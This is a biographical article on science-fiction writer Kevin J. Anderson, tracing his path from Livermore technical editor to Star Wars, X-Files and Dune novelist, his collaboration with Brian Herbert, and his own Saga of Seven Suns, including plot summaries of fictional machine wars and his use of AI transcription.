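# Kevin J. Anderson: Novelist, Dune Co-author, Publisher and Teacher

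## From technical writer to Star Wars and X-Files novelist

Kevin J. Anderson is an American science-fiction writer, born in Racine, Wisconsin, in 1962. His best-known books are set in worlds other people created: Star Wars, The X-Files and above all Dune, a series he continues with Brian Herbert, the son of its creator, Frank Herbert. He has also written long series of his own, and he runs a small press and teaches publishing. As of February 2026, he had more than 190 books, with over 24 million copies in print in 34 languages, according to The Creative Penn (2026), a podcast for authors.

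### Breaking in

Anderson grew up in Oregon, Wisconsin, a small town outside Madison, and says he has wanted to write since he saw the film *The War of the Worlds* at age five. He began mailing stories to magazines early in high school and tracked which editors had rejected which stories on index cards in a recipe box. In *Slushpile Memories*, he recalls collecting 80 rejection slips before his first acceptance, a one-page story in a magazine of Wisconsin high-school writing that paid him in copies. A year later, as a senior, he sold a story to the small-press magazine *Space and Time* for $12.50, less than he had spent on postage by then.

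In October 1979 Stanley Schmidt, the editor of *Analog*, a magazine that insists on sound science, sent Anderson a long rejection letter that was more useful to him than a cheque. The story was set on an alien planet, and Schmidt objected that Anderson stopped the action to explain background and that his creatures lived alone on an otherwise lifeless world, which no animal can do. He told Anderson to start from the planet's formation, work out how life evolved there, and let the story follow, and he included a reading list. According to *Analog…for most of my life* (Anderson, 2011), Anderson made his first sale to a professional magazine in 1985, to *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*. He kept collecting rejection slips, and at one writers' conference he won a trophy as "The Writer with No Future" because his slips weighed more than anyone else's.

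At the University of Wisconsin–Madison he earned a degree in physics and astronomy with a minor in Russian history. He wanted material to write about more than lessons in how to write, or, as he told Moe (2022) in *From "Alien" Child to Sci-Fi Sensation*, "ingredients, not cookbooks". Sources disagree on the year of his degree. Western Colorado University's *Kevin J. Anderson MFA*, the staff page of his present employer, gives 1981. The reference entry *Anderson, Kevin J. 1962- (Kevin James Anderson)* gives 1982, and Moe, writing in Madison's own alumni magazine, put him in the class of 1983. He was still a high-school senior when Schmidt wrote to him in October 1979, so a 1981 degree would mean that he finished in about a year. The most likely date is 1983, which is also when he started work.

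Anderson worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons and does energy and computing research. His parents had pointed out that he earned about $30 from freelance writing one year and $70 the next, and that he would need a day job. At Livermore he edited scientific papers and safety manuals and saw them through publication. He had a security clearance, but he told White in *A Conversation With Kevin J. Anderson* that most secret documents were dull, since a single number in a table could make a 300-page report classified. He wrote fiction at lunch, in the evenings and at weekends. He also met two future co-authors there: the copy editor Rebecca Moesta, whom he later married, and the physicist Doug Beason.

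Accounts also differ on how long he stayed. Western Colorado University gives 14 years, and Lifeboat Foundation's *Kevin J. Anderson* gives 15. But in a September 1995 interview for the comics publisher Dark Horse, he told Winston (1995) that he had just retired after 12. Twelve is almost certainly right, because he gave that figure soon after leaving and it matches the dates 1983 to 1995 in the reference entry.

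In the mid-1980s, Anderson's agent was offering publishers *Gamearth*, the first volume of a fantasy trilogy, and Anderson was ready to start the second. The agent advised him to write something unrelated instead, because a second volume would be worthless if the trilogy found no buyer. Anderson wrote *Resurrection, Inc.*, inspired by the Rush album *Grace Under Pressure*, and it became the first novel he sold. In the book, a company fits fresh corpses with microprocessor brains and synthetic hearts and sells them as obedient Servants, who are supposed to remember nothing of their lives, but some of them begin to remember.

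Signet, a paperback imprint of New American Library, bought *Resurrection, Inc.* The advance against royalties was $4,000, according to a 2002 profile in *Publishers Weekly*. Signet's editor, John Silbersack, asked what else Anderson had and bought the trilogy too. In *25 Years as a Published Novelist*, Anderson (2013) recalls going from no novels sold to four in four weeks, two of them not yet written. *Resurrection, Inc.* appeared in July 1988 and was nominated for the Bram Stoker Award, a horror prize, for best first novel. Barbara Bannon's review in *Publishers Weekly* described it as "familiar in outline" but well plotted and lively.

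### Hard science fiction with Doug Beason

Anderson wrote eight novels with Beason. The early ones are hard science fiction, in which the plot depends on technical problems and the solutions must be consistent with known science.

*Lifeline* (1990) begins with a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union, which strands the people living in three space stations and a Moon base. Each group has something the others lack. A Filipino station has a genetic engineer whose fast-growing "wall-kelp" can feed everyone, an American station has an exceptionally strong fibre, and the Soviet crew can put itself into suspended animation. Nobody can send help from Earth, so the survivors must find ways to reach one another and share. The director of the American station ejects 150 employees whom he rates as under-performing. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Anderson, Kevin J* calls the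 book a fine example of hard science fiction, but adds that its authors were unlucky because the superpower war they imagined became much less likely in the months before publication. Tom Easton, in *Analog*, enjoyed the problem-solving but complained about the pacing and about how quickly new inventions turned up to save everyone.

In *The Trinity Paradox* (1991), an attempt to disable a warhead goes wrong and sends Elizabeth Devane, an anti-nuclear activist, back to Los Alamos in 1943. She tries to sabotage the atomic bomb from inside the project, but instead changes the course of the Second World War and of nuclear technology, and becomes as dangerous as the scientists she condemns. In *Assemblers of Infinity* (1993), investigators die soon after reaching a suspicious site on the Moon, and researchers on Earth come to suspect nanotechnology (machines built at microscopic scale) and possibly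 an invasion. *Assemblers of Infinity* was nominated for the Nebula, the award of the American science-fiction writers' association. Roland Green, in *Booklist*, called it "Tom-Clancy-meets-space-advocacy".

The murder mystery *Virtual Destruction* (1996) is set in the Livermore laboratory itself, where the staff hide classified papers from the detective. Bantam published the first three books, and that mattered most for Anderson's career because Bantam also had the right to publish Star Wars novels.

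### How a tie-in novel gets made

A tie-in novel is set in a film, television or game world that another company owns and licenses. That company, the licensor, approves what authors write in its world. For Star Wars, the licensor was George Lucas's company, Lucasfilm. Anderson's *Jedi Academy* trilogy, which Bantam published in 1994, shows the whole process.

Anderson had ten novels in print when Bantam, without telling him, suggested him to Lucasfilm. Lucasfilm read his books, liked them and invited him to write three sequels to the films. In an online chat that the host of a Star Wars forum preserved as Usticke (1995), *AUTHORTALK*, he said Lucasfilm telephoned him, but in Fantha Tracks' *Vintage Interview* (2000) he said his editor did. In both accounts, the publisher nominates and the licensor chooses, and both look for someone who has already finished books of his own. Anderson has for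 years advised aspiring Star Wars writers to establish themselves first.

Timothy Zahn's *Heir to the Empire* had reached number one on the *New York Times* list, surprising publishing people who thought Star Wars was dead, and Lucasfilm and Bantam now expected a long run of books. In *Interviews with Star Wars Expanded Universe Authors*, Anderson told McCausland about a meeting at Skywalker Ranch, Lucas's headquarters, to decide how the books would relate to one another. The group chose a continuous history, in which each novel had to fit the events of earlier ones, rather than separate adventures that could be read in any order, like the Star Trek novels. The authors then had to read each other's books and share their plans by telephone.

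Then the author writes an outline, and the licensor approves it before the author starts drafting. In Anderson's outline, Luke Skywalker, a survivor of the massacre of the Jedi Knights, gathers people with the same powers and opens a school for them. His most gifted pupil, Kyp Durron, turns to evil, steals a superweapon called the Sun Crusher and goes on a killing spree before he redeems himself. Dave Wolverton, who wrote a Star Wars novel at about the same time, told McCausland that he faxed his outline to the editors, that Lucas signed off on each point, and that Lucasfilm read the finished manuscript to check that he had written what he promised.

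Lucasfilm's approval process changed parts of the trilogy. Anderson proposed killing Mon Mothma, the head of the new government, and Lucasfilm told him to let her recover. Fans disliked the trilogy's devices for detecting Jedi powers, and Anderson answered, in messages collected in *Kevin J. Anderson Messages from AOL* (Usticke, 1995), that he had added them at the last minute because he was asked to. Lucasfilm staff also objected to his treating "spice", the cargo Han Solo used to smuggle, as a narcotic, since that made a hero into a drug dealer. They proposed a food flavouring instead. The two sides wrote to Lucas, who replied that of course it was a drug, and Anderson then gave it some medical uses as a compromise. The approved outline killed the enemy admiral Daala at the end of the second book, but Anderson brought her back after his test readers protested.

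Publishers usually pay novelists an advance and then royalties. In his interviews about the trilogy, Anderson discusses printings and bestseller lists but gives no figure for his Star Wars advance or royalty rate. The index of the trade magazine Locus marks the one-volume edition of the trilogy "Copyrighted by Lucasfilm". Bantam published the three books in paperback within eight months, whereas Zahn's had come out in hardcover a year apart. By Anderson's account, Anderson's were the three bestselling science-fiction books of 1994, and *Jedi Search*, the first of them, had gone through more than fifty printings by 2014.

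### Darksaber, the comics, Young Jedi Knights and The X-Files

The trilogy sold well, Anderson delivered on time, and Lucasfilm kept giving him work. By his count, he did 54 projects for the company, including three anthologies that he edited. The first, *Tales from the Mos Eisley Cantina*, shipped nearly half a million copies, even though publishers expect anthologies to fail.

*Darksaber* (1995), his first Star Wars hardcover, continues the trilogy. The Hutts, a species of gangsters, obtain the Death Star plans and build its planet-killing laser for themselves. Fans were already joking about the "superweapon of the week", and many saw the Hutts' laser as another example. Anderson, drawing on his time at Livermore, replies that the novel is about nuclear proliferation. He argues that a government that has built such a weapon keeps building more, and then the plans leak. This is a fair account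 of the premise, but he concedes that some readers saw only another Death Star.

He had more freedom in comics. Dark Horse's *Tales of the Jedi* is set some 4,000 to 5,000 years before the films, so there was little for an author to contradict. Exar Kun, an ancient spirit in the *Jedi Academy* books, needed a past, and Anderson asked Tom Veitch, the writer of *Tales of the Jedi*, for a guest issue about it. Veitch suggested a war that would wreck half the galaxy. They plotted twelve issues together, and Anderson wrote the last six alone. Lucas had told Anderson to make Exar Kun a "Dark Lord of the Sith", Darth Vader's title, but nobody had defined the term. Anderson told Gilman (1996) that he and Veitch sent Lucas a two-page questionnaire about what a Dark Lord could and could not do, and that Lucas supplied the rules.

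*Young Jedi Knights* (1995–98), a series of fourteen short novels Anderson wrote with Moesta, follows the teenage twins of Han Solo and Princess Leia at Luke's school. The couple plotted each book together, wrote separate chapters and edited each other's work. The series reached the *New York Times* bestseller list and won a Golden Duck Award for children's science fiction.

HarperPrism published his three X-Files novels in the same years. *Ground Zero* (1995) reached number one on the London *Sunday Times* list, and readers of the British magazine *SFX* voted it the best science-fiction novel of the year. *Ruins* (1996) was the first X-Files novel to make the *New York Times* list. The third, *Antibodies*, followed in 1997. Anderson has said he took some of the X-Files material directly from his daily work at the laboratory.

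Reviews of this work were mostly favourable. Ingrid von Hausen, in *Kliatt*, called *Jedi Search* a "rollicking SF adventure", and Carl Hays, in *Booklist*, put Anderson ahead of the other Star Wars novelists in popularity and "sheer storytelling power". *Publishers Weekly* noted how often *Star Wars: Darksaber* returns to familiar scenes and lines from the films. The *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* credits his tie-ins with "vigour and good sense", but remarks that a personal note can be hard to detect in such work. Anderson told Fantha Tracks that a tie-in writer has a contract with the reader, who has paid for the humour, monsters and space battles of the films, and that experiments belong in the author's own books.

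The fans online were much harsher. In the Usenet thread that followed Usticke's reposted messages, Jason Seaver argued that every Anderson book took up a place in Bantam's schedule that a better writer could have filled. Anderson pointed to his sales. A reader named Bethany answered that she bought whatever Star Wars books appeared, and had finished his trilogy even after realising that she did not like it. Anderson replied that if the audience were captive, every Star Wars book would sell the same number of copies, and they did not. He is right that readers were choosing, but the books also differed in price and format, and his trilogy was in cheap paperback. His sales show that he had a very large readership, but they are weak evidence of what those readers thought of him.

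### The bargain

The tie-ins eventually gave Anderson an income from fiction. He kept the Livermore job through the *Jedi Academy* books, and Publishers Weekly reports that he went full-time only after eleven bestsellers. When he left in 1995, he had about 25 projects under contract. The readers he gained were probably as valuable as the money. He believes that many Star Wars fans followed him to his other books. When he approached Brian Herbert, he used his tie-in credits to show that he could write in someone else's universe. That approach led to their $3 million Dune contract in 1997.

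In exchange he gave up ownership, and with it any say in how his work was used. When a Fox television executive raised the idea of a *Young Jedi Knights* cartoon, Lucasfilm ruled it out until after the new films. Later novelists made Daala, whom Anderson wrote as a reckless killer, a head of state. In *I, Jedi*, Michael Stackpole put a new hero into the events of the trilogy. Stackpole says in *I, Jedi Rivalry?* that he meant no attack and talked it over with Anderson beforehand, but this was a professional courtesy, as Anderson had no right to be consulted.

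The largest loss of this kind came in 2014, when Lucasfilm, which was preparing new films, declared that the existing novels and comics no longer counted as official Star Wars history and relabelled them "Legends". The shared chronology that Anderson had helped plan at Skywalker Ranch was no longer binding. His books stayed on sale, but the new films did not have to follow his version of Luke's academy or anything built on it.

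Anderson took this calmly. "Lucasfilm owns all that stuff; we were writers for hire," he told McCausland, adding that a film director would naturally want to tell his own story. He had already said much the same in the 1995 chat, where he saw little chance of films from his books because Lucasfilm would want to surprise its audience. Some of his inventions survived anyway; he traces Darth Maul's double-bladed lightsaber, for example, to the *Tales of the Jedi* comics.

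The trade was on the whole good for Anderson, partly because of when he made it. He had already written ten novels, so Star Wars was never his only work, and Lucasfilm let him choose his own story at a time when few other Star Wars novels existed. Later writers had less freedom. Liptak recounts in *Building a Galaxy* that when the licence passed from Bantam to Del Rey at the end of the 1990s, Lucasfilm moved away from authors pitching their own stories and took tighter control of the plot. Even with good timing, Anderson gave up some control over his books. He reissued *Resurrection, Inc.* through his own press after its editions with other publishers had ended, but he cannot do the same with *Jedi Search*, which has sold far more copies.

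## Continuing Frank Herbert's Dune with Brian Herbert

Dune also belongs to other people, but this time one of them, Frank Herbert's son Brian, became Anderson's co-author. Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) takes place in a far-future empire that depends on spice, a drug that prolongs life and makes travel between the stars possible. Spice comes only from the desert planet Arrakis. Paul Atreides leads the desert people to victory and becomes emperor, and his followers then kill billions in a holy war. Herbert wrote five sequels and died in 1986 with the story unfinished. Brian, also a novelist, has continued it with Anderson since 1999. Together they have written seventeen Dune novels, compared with Frank Herbert's six.

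### The contract and the notes

Kirkus Reviews noted in 1999 that rumours had circulated since Frank Herbert's death that his son Brian would continue the series. In Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Brian Herbert* (2018), Brian says that he and his father had talked of writing a Dune novel together, and that he later spent five years on his father's biography. The collaboration began when Anderson approached him.

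Anderson wanted to write Dune 7, the sequel to *Chapterhouse: Dune* that Frank Herbert had planned, but Brian Herbert wanted to go back 10,000 years to the Butlerian Jihad, the war in which humanity destroyed its thinking machines. As he told Neuman in 2009, they decided instead to write about the core characters of *Dune* itself. Their first three novels are about Paul's father, Duke Leto, and his allies and enemies in the decades before *Dune*.

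Prequels were also the safer choice at the time, because neither Anderson nor Brian Herbert yet knew how Frank Herbert had meant to end the story. In 2004 they told the Russian magazine *Mir Fantastiki* that they had already sent publishers their proposal for *House Atreides* when they found Frank Herbert's outline, and then had to make some changes.

Brian Herbert knew only that his father had been going through his last two Dune novels with a yellow highlighter when he died, until an estate lawyer called to ask what he wanted done with two safe-deposit boxes he had never heard of. According to *The Final Conclusion of the Dune Series*, the notice for a talk Herbert and Anderson gave at Microsoft, the outlines had been in the boxes for more than a decade. The Dune 7 outline was about 30 pages long. Brian Herbert then found another 1,000 pages of working notes in his attic, though Anderson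 said in 2004 that there were more than 3,000 pages and that they were in a garage. He and Anderson turned the short outline into two long novels. Readers have only their descriptions of the outline, so nobody else can say how much of those novels is Frank Herbert's.

Bantam bought the three prequels in November 1997. Quinn (1997), in *Bantam Pays $3M for 'Dune' Prequels by Herbert's Son*, put the bid at "about $1 million a book", a trade estimate rather than a published figure. The deal covered only North American hardcover and paperback rights. Even if Anderson received only half, his share of one book would have been over a hundred times the $4,000 advance for his first novel.

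The timing helped Anderson, because Bantam had just withdrawn from the bidding for books tied to the new *Star Wars* films, which Ballantine won. *Dune* had nearly 10 million copies in print and its sequels another 5 million, so Bantam was replacing *Star Wars* with another proven series. It also already knew how well Anderson's books sold. Bantam outbid Simon & Schuster and Putnam, Frank Herbert's earlier publishers.

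### How they write a book together

Before he and Anderson wrote anything together, Brian Herbert spent a year compiling a concordance, or detailed index, to his father's six novels. It fills 600 single-spaced pages and lets him look up a character's eye colour, or every page that describes the Bene Gesserit, the sisterhood that secretly schemes to influence the empire's rulers. He does much of the checking for the Dune books that Lucasfilm did for Star Wars, and he can do it before a chapter is written.

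The two men start a book by brainstorming a story, which they then propose to a publisher. Anderson outlines his long novels chapter by chapter, up to 90 chapters, and changes the outline as he writes. The two divide the storylines by temperament and training. Anderson, who has a physics degree, tends to draft the scientific ones, and Herbert, who studied sociology, tends to draft the more philosophical ones, such as those about the Bene Gesserit. Anderson told Westword for *First Season of Dune* in December 2024 that he dictates his chapters into a recorder while hiking in the Colorado mountains. Each man then rewrites the other's chapters. Herbert says this goes smoothly because their syntax and dialogue were already similar.

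### The novels and their sales

Bantam published the first trilogy, and Tor has published the novels since 2002.

| Sub-series | Novels | When the story takes place |
|---|---|---|
| Prelude to Dune | *House Atreides* (1999), *House Harkonnen* (2000), *House Corrino* (2001) | The decades before *Dune* |
| Legends of Dune | *The Butlerian Jihad* (2002), *The Machine Crusade* (2003), *The Battle of Corrin* (2004) | More than 10,000 years before *Dune* |
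| Dune 7 | *Hunters of Dune* (2006), *Sandworms of Dune* (2007) | After *Chapterhouse: Dune* |
| Heroes of Dune | *Paul of Dune* (2008), *The Winds of Dune* (2009), *Princess of Dune* (2023) | Around and between Frank Herbert's early novels |
| Great Schools of Dune | *Sisterhood of Dune* (2012), *Mentats of Dune* (2014), *Navigators of Dune* (2016) | About a century after the Jihad |
| Caladan | *The Duke of Caladan* (2020), followed by *The Lady of Caladan* (2021) and *The Heir of Caladan* (2022) | Just before *Dune* |

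Brian Herbert and Anderson deliberately keep the trilogies separate. In Looper's *Writers Brian Herbert And Kevin J. Anderson Discuss The Enduring Legacy*, a joint interview from 2022, Anderson said that a newcomer should start with *Dune* and could then read any of the trilogies, without having to finish them all to get the payoff. The two planned four volumes of Heroes of Dune but postponed the last two because they had become more interested in how the great schools began. In Dune News Net's *Q&A* (2020), Anderson attributed the four-year gap after *Navigators of Dune* to their work on the film, comics and games, and to a need to recharge.

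The early books sold well. *House Atreides* reached number 12 on the *New York Times* list, and *House Harkonnen* and *House Corrino* both reached number 8. According to Publishers Weekly's *And a Thrilling Third* (2001), *House Corrino* had 130,000 copies in print within two weeks of publication. Publishers Weekly's *Doin Dune Duty* (2002) reported that the three novels had spent 17 weeks in all on the magazine's charts and that *The Butlerian Jihad* had entered its fiction list at number 7. *The Butlerian Jihad* began the trilogy that critics dispute most, which also did best on the charts. It and *The Machine Crusade* reached number 7 on the *New York Times* list, and *The Battle of Corrin* reached number 9. Later volumes placed lower, with *The Winds of Dune* reaching number 15 and *Sisterhood of Dune* and *Mentats of Dune* entering at 23 and 17.

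The first reviews were favorable. Publishers Weekly, reviewing *House Atreides*, called the job "daunting" and said Herbert and Anderson had "met the challenge admirably".

### The war against the thinking machines

The Legends of Dune trilogy tells the story Brian Herbert had wanted to write from the start. More than a thousand years before the trilogy opens, a small group of ambitious humans, the Titans, seized an empire whose people had grown idle because machines did their work. The Titans had their brains moved into armoured mechanical bodies and became nearly immortal tyrants. One of them, Xerxes, left more and more of the governing to an artificial intelligence, Omnius, which took over. Omnius rules hundreds of planets through a copy of itself on each, and ships carry updates between the copies to keep them alike. The Titans still serve Omnius and resent it, and a league of free planets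 holds out against both.

Erasmus is a robot who keeps his mind separate from Omnius. He experiments on his slaves to understand human beings. One of the slaves is Serena Butler, a captured young politician from the free planets. When Erasmus decides that her small son is a distraction, he drops the boy from a balcony. The slaves on Earth revolt, the free planets destroy Earth's machines with atomic weapons, and Serena becomes the figurehead of a holy war.

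The war lasts nearly a century. Serena dies a martyr in *The Machine Crusade*. In *The Battle of Corrin*, Omnius spreads a plague, and in response the humans attack the machine planets with new ships that cross space almost instantly. They destroy every copy of Omnius but one and kill the human slaves on those planets. The last copy, on Corrin, surrounds itself with human hostages. Vorian Atreides, the human commander and a Titan's son, orders the attack anyway. Abulurd Harkonnen, one of his officers, disables the fleet's guns to save the hostages, and Vorian has him branded a coward. This starts the feud between the two families in *Dune*. The Bene Gesserit, the imperial dynasty and the guild that controls space travel also date from this war.

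### The dispute over the Jihad

Frank Herbert never told this story himself, but he left scattered references to it. The most important comes early in *Dune*, when a Bene Gesserit Reverend Mother tells Paul that men once "turned their thinking over to machines" in the hope of becoming free, but that this allowed "other men with machines to enslave them". The commandment that came out of the war forbids "a machine in the likeness of a human mind". In the common reading, given in Popular Science's *'Dune' tried to warn us against AI*, people relied so heavily on their machines that a class of technocrats came to rule them, and the rebels feared those technocrats more than the machines. In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), the emperor Leto II says the war was against a "machine-attitude" as much as against machines.

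Critics charge that the trilogy replaces all this with a robot uprising. John Snider, of the website *SciFi Dimensions*, called its machine characters "cartoonish" and "little different than Harkonnens with metal faces". Another reader complained in a 2026 blog titled *Star Wars stole from Dune; now Dune steals from Star Wars*. Gavia Baker-Whitelaw made a similar point about the television version of the war, writing for GamesRadar+ in November 2024 that its opening looks like *The Terminator*, whereas Frank Herbert's war was a struggle over human consciousness, after which people had to train their own minds.

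Some critics object to continuing the series at all. Jon Michaud wrote in *The New Yorker* in 2013 that turning Dune into a franchise had gone a long way towards "obscuring the power of the original novel". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Herbert, Frank* calls the new books "routine" but says they have not seriously diminished the effect of the originals.

Frank Herbert's own text provides the best defence of the trilogy. His glossary to *Dune* defines the Butlerian Jihad as a crusade against "computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots", so his son and Anderson did not invent the robots. In *God Emperor of Dune*, Leto also describes a proposed weapon with a machine mind that would improve itself and hunt down living things. The trilogy keeps the Reverend Mother's account as well. The Titans are the "other men with machines" she describes, and Omnius gains power only because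 one of them stops doing his own work.

Brian Herbert and Anderson have replied in more general terms. In 2018 a reader asked Herbert why admirers of the original six should read the new books, and he answered that they follow his father's canon and bring new readers to *Dune*. Another reader asked about a fan theory that the *Terminator* films came from the Butlerian Jihad. Herbert said that he had noticed the resemblance too, and that *Dune* came first. *Dune* did come first, but *The Terminator* (1984) came out 18 years before *The Butlerian Jihad*, so his answer doesn't address whether the trilogy borrowed from the films. Anderson has defended borrowing in general. He told Looper that when something he has read, such as Larry McMurtry's western *Lonesome Dove*, influences a *Dune* scene, this is "a conversation" and not theft. He was not talking about *Star Wars* or the thinking machines.

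Some reviewers admired the trilogy. The *Publishers Weekly* reviewer thought the intricate plotting and "philosophical musings" of *The Butlerian Jihad* would have made Frank Herbert proud. Even Snider, who found the earlier House books "pulpy", conceded that they made difficult ideas accessible to a general audience.

The critics are right that the trilogy simplifies Frank Herbert's war, but wrong if they mean that his war had no robots in it. His few sentences about it raise the question of why people would give up thinking for themselves and who gains when they do. The trilogy answers that in its backstory, set a thousand years before the first chapter, and then turns to a war against machines that are obviously enemies rather than conveniences. Omnius and Erasmus return as the enemy in *Sandworms of Dune*, so this version of the war shapes the ending of the series.

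Herbert and Anderson come closer to the original question in the Great Schools trilogy. Omnius has lost, and people now argue with one another about how much to depend on machines. A popular movement under Manford Torondo roams the planets smashing any machine it finds. Josef Venport, a shipping magnate, wants to salvage the machines for profit, and some of the schools that train human minds are hiding forbidden technology. Publishers Weekly called *Sisterhood of Dune* a "shallow but fun" mixture of space opera and soap opera.

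### What Anderson has said about AI

Anderson's recorded remarks on AI are about the software he uses for writing. The fullest are in The Creative Penn's *Building A Long Term Author Business, Dictation, Kickstarter, and Short Story Collections*, an interview dated 20 January 2025. For years he had sent his recordings to a typing service, which took about two days and charged about a penny a word, or $1,000 for a 100,000-word novel. In February 2024 another writer who dictates showed him AI transcription. He now runs his recordings through a program called MacWhisper while he eats lunch, and it adds the paragraph breaks and quotation marks. He said it took him some time to get the program not to rewrite his words. The notes to The Publishing Performance Show, another podcast for authors, also list MacWhisper among his tools.

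Anderson told The Creative Penn that he was "not an anti-AI person" but did not want to put people out of work, and he worried about the typists who had depended on him. A friend pointed out that a decent typing service was probably already using AI for its first drafts, and Anderson saw no reason to pay someone else to run a program he could run himself. He does not want AI to write for him, because he enjoys making up the story as he walks. He said computers are "supposed to take the grunt work away, not the fun work". He does not discuss AI as a danger to humanity in that interview, or in his 2020, 2022 and 2024 interviews about Dune. In 2018, Brian Herbert listed a warning to "beware of thinking machines" among his father's messages, but the wording is Brian's.

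### Comics, films and *Dune: Prophecy*

Anderson and Brian Herbert have also adapted Dune into comics, a medium in which Anderson has more experience than Herbert. BOOM! Studios published their versions of the three House novels between 2020 and 2024, in 12, 12 and 8 issues. Anderson told Dune News Net that each issue of *House Atreides* had to be 22 pages, so he rearranged the story to divide it into equal parts. The 12 issues gave him 264 pages to adapt a 624-page novel.

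For *Dune* itself, Abrams gave them three volumes and let them decide the length. Brian Herbert wrote a detailed outline of his father's novel, and Anderson chose what to use from the outline and the book. They kept Frank Herbert's scenes in their original order and, Anderson says, changed nothing in the story. During long conversations, the pictures show the desert or people walking through caves, so the reader doesn't get page after page of talking heads.

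Their role in the films has been advisory. In 2009 both men were technical advisers on a *Dune* film that Peter Berg was planning and sat in on a script meeting, but Berg never made the film. Denis Villeneuve, who directed the 2021 and 2024 films, hired Anderson as a consultant, according to Westword.

Anderson has a larger claim on *Dune: Prophecy*, an HBO series whose six-episode first season began on 17 November 2024. The series is based on one of his Dune novels, *Sisterhood of Dune*, which its makers optioned. Lucasfilm, by contrast, had set aside his Star Wars novels when it made new films. The series follows two Harkonnen sisters, Valya and Tula, who run the young sisterhood, and its flashbacks use some material from the Great Schools novels. Alison Schapker led the writing. Westword calls Anderson a co-producer, but listings of the show's credits name him as a producer, a higher rank,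 and Brian Herbert as an executive producer. Anderson's name also appeared on a billboard for the show on Hollywood Boulevard.

His newest Dune project is a two-volume graphic novel adaptation of Frank Herbert's *Dune Messiah*, in which Paul is emperor and his enemies are conspiring against him. Colbert (2026) previewed the first volume in *The 'Dune Messiah' Graphic Novel Wastes No Time Answering What Happens*. Brian Herbert and Anderson wrote the volume, and Michael Shelfer, who worked with them on the *House Harkonnen* comic, drew it. Abrams set publication for 3 November 2026, the month before the planned release of Villeneuve's third Dune film.

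## His own series and how he writes them

Anderson's largest original series is *The Saga of Seven Suns*, seven novels published between 2002 and 2008. He told White in 2003 that after Star Wars and Dune, he wanted to write something "all my own". Terry Brooks, George R. R. Martin and Robert Jordan were selling fantasy series of many thick volumes, and he wondered why nobody did the same with science fiction.

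He took the politics, economics and plots within plots from Dune, and drew on Star Wars for the humour, space battles and aliens that Dune lacks. In 2002 he told Publishers Weekly that the series was "right in between Star Wars and Dune".

### The Saga of Seven Suns

Humans have settled many planets with a faster-than-light drive that an old alien race, the Ildirans, shared with them. *Hidden Empire*, the first book, opens with an experiment in which Earth's government uses an ancient alien device to turn a gas giant like Jupiter into a small sun, so that people can live on its frozen moons. Nobody on Earth knows that anything lives inside the planet. The experiment kills millions of hydrogues, beings from the high-pressure depths of gas giants, and hydrogues from other planets retaliate. They forbid anyone to approach a gas giant, which cuts off the supply of ekti, the starship fuel that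 comes from their atmospheres.

Anderson worked out the device with Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, over a bottle of wine on a hotel balcony. It sends a neutron star, the very dense remnant of a dead star, into the planet's core. Anderson says the physics works if someone has the means to put the star there.

Three human groups compete during the war. The Terran Hanseatic League, a commercial government, rules Earth and most of the colonies. Its chairman, Basil Wenceslas, makes the decisions, and a king with no power presents them to the public. Anderson got the idea for the king from Tony the Tiger, the cartoon mascot of a breakfast cereal, because he thought a government of businessmen would want a likeable spokesman. The new king, Peter, realises he will take the blame for the chairman's mistakes and starts making decisions himself. The Roamers, secretive clans who live where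 nobody else will, mine the ekti. The green priests of the forest planet Theroc can speak to its intelligent trees and, through them, to each other across any distance. Radio messages between stars would take years, so the League depends on priests who have little interest in working for it.

The Ildirans have known about the hydrogues for thousands of years and kept quiet. Their emperor is secretly breeding a telepath who can negotiate with the hydrogues, and he imprisons Nira, a green priest his son loves, to bear children for the project.

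Anderson deliberately gave these groups roles from epic fantasy. The Ildirans, a beautiful race in decline, are his elves, and the green priests are his tree spirits. The hydrogues are the dragon guarding the treasure that the Roamers come to take. Brian Herbert worried that the Roamers were too similar to the desert people of *Dune*, but Anderson thought the two cultures were entirely different.

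The series also has thinking machines, but unlike Omnius in the Dune books, they do not look like enemies at first. The Klikiss, an insect-like race that vanished long ago, left behind black, beetle-shaped robots. The robots are cooperative and claim not to remember what happened to their makers, but they turned on the Klikiss and plan to exterminate humanity too. Anderson told White that the lie is in plain sight, but readers miss it because they do not expect robots to lie. The League copies the robots' technology to build mechanical soldiers, which follow hidden programming in the fifth book and seize most of Earth's battleships. The humans are in danger because they relied on a machine they found useful, which is closer to Frank Herbert's warning than Omnius's open tyranny is.

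Anderson did not expect anything like this to happen in reality. When White asked him in 2003 whether AI was dangerous, he said that computers would not take over and that people would instead put memory chips in their own heads. He could not see what a robot would want a human to do.

To prepare for a story with this many viewpoints, Anderson wrote a hundred single-spaced pages of notes on the characters and their cities, and hired the comics artist Igor Kordey to draw them. Kordey faxed him about twenty pages of sketches a day, some of which gave him new storylines. By October 2003, with two volumes out, Anderson had already delivered the third, drafted the fourth and outlined the fifth. In 2002 he had planned five books, but the manuscript of the third came to 1,400 pages, twice as long as either of the first two, so he split it and changed the climax.

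He also helped readers who forget earlier events by opening the second volume with a summary of the first and including a glossary at the back that identifies everyone. The books came out about a year apart because he thinks it unfair to leave readers on a cliffhanger for five years. He told The Publishing Performance Show in 2024 that he keeps a series in his head, rereads it after a long break, and wishes he had listed the planets and characters as he went. His test readers catch many of the contradictions.

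Reviewers liked the beginning of the series better than the end. *Publishers Weekly* called *Hidden Empire* a "stellar launch", though the website SF Signal found it "rather pedestrian" with some cool ideas. By the sixth book, *Metal Swarm*, *Publishers Weekly* complained of an "unwieldy cast of characters", and the critic Paul Di Filippo thought the main characters had hardly changed since the start. With so many viewpoints, each character gets only a small part of each book, so the events have to hold the reader's interest.

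### The Saga of Shadows and the 2015 Hugo Awards

The trilogy *The Saga of Shadows* (2014–16) begins twenty years after the war. The exiled Klikiss robots join forces with the Shana Rei, beings of darkness that want to destroy all intelligent life. Anderson says he wrote 120,000 words of the first book, *The Dark Between the Stars*, in October 2012 and another 120,000 in November, or nearly 4,000 words a day.

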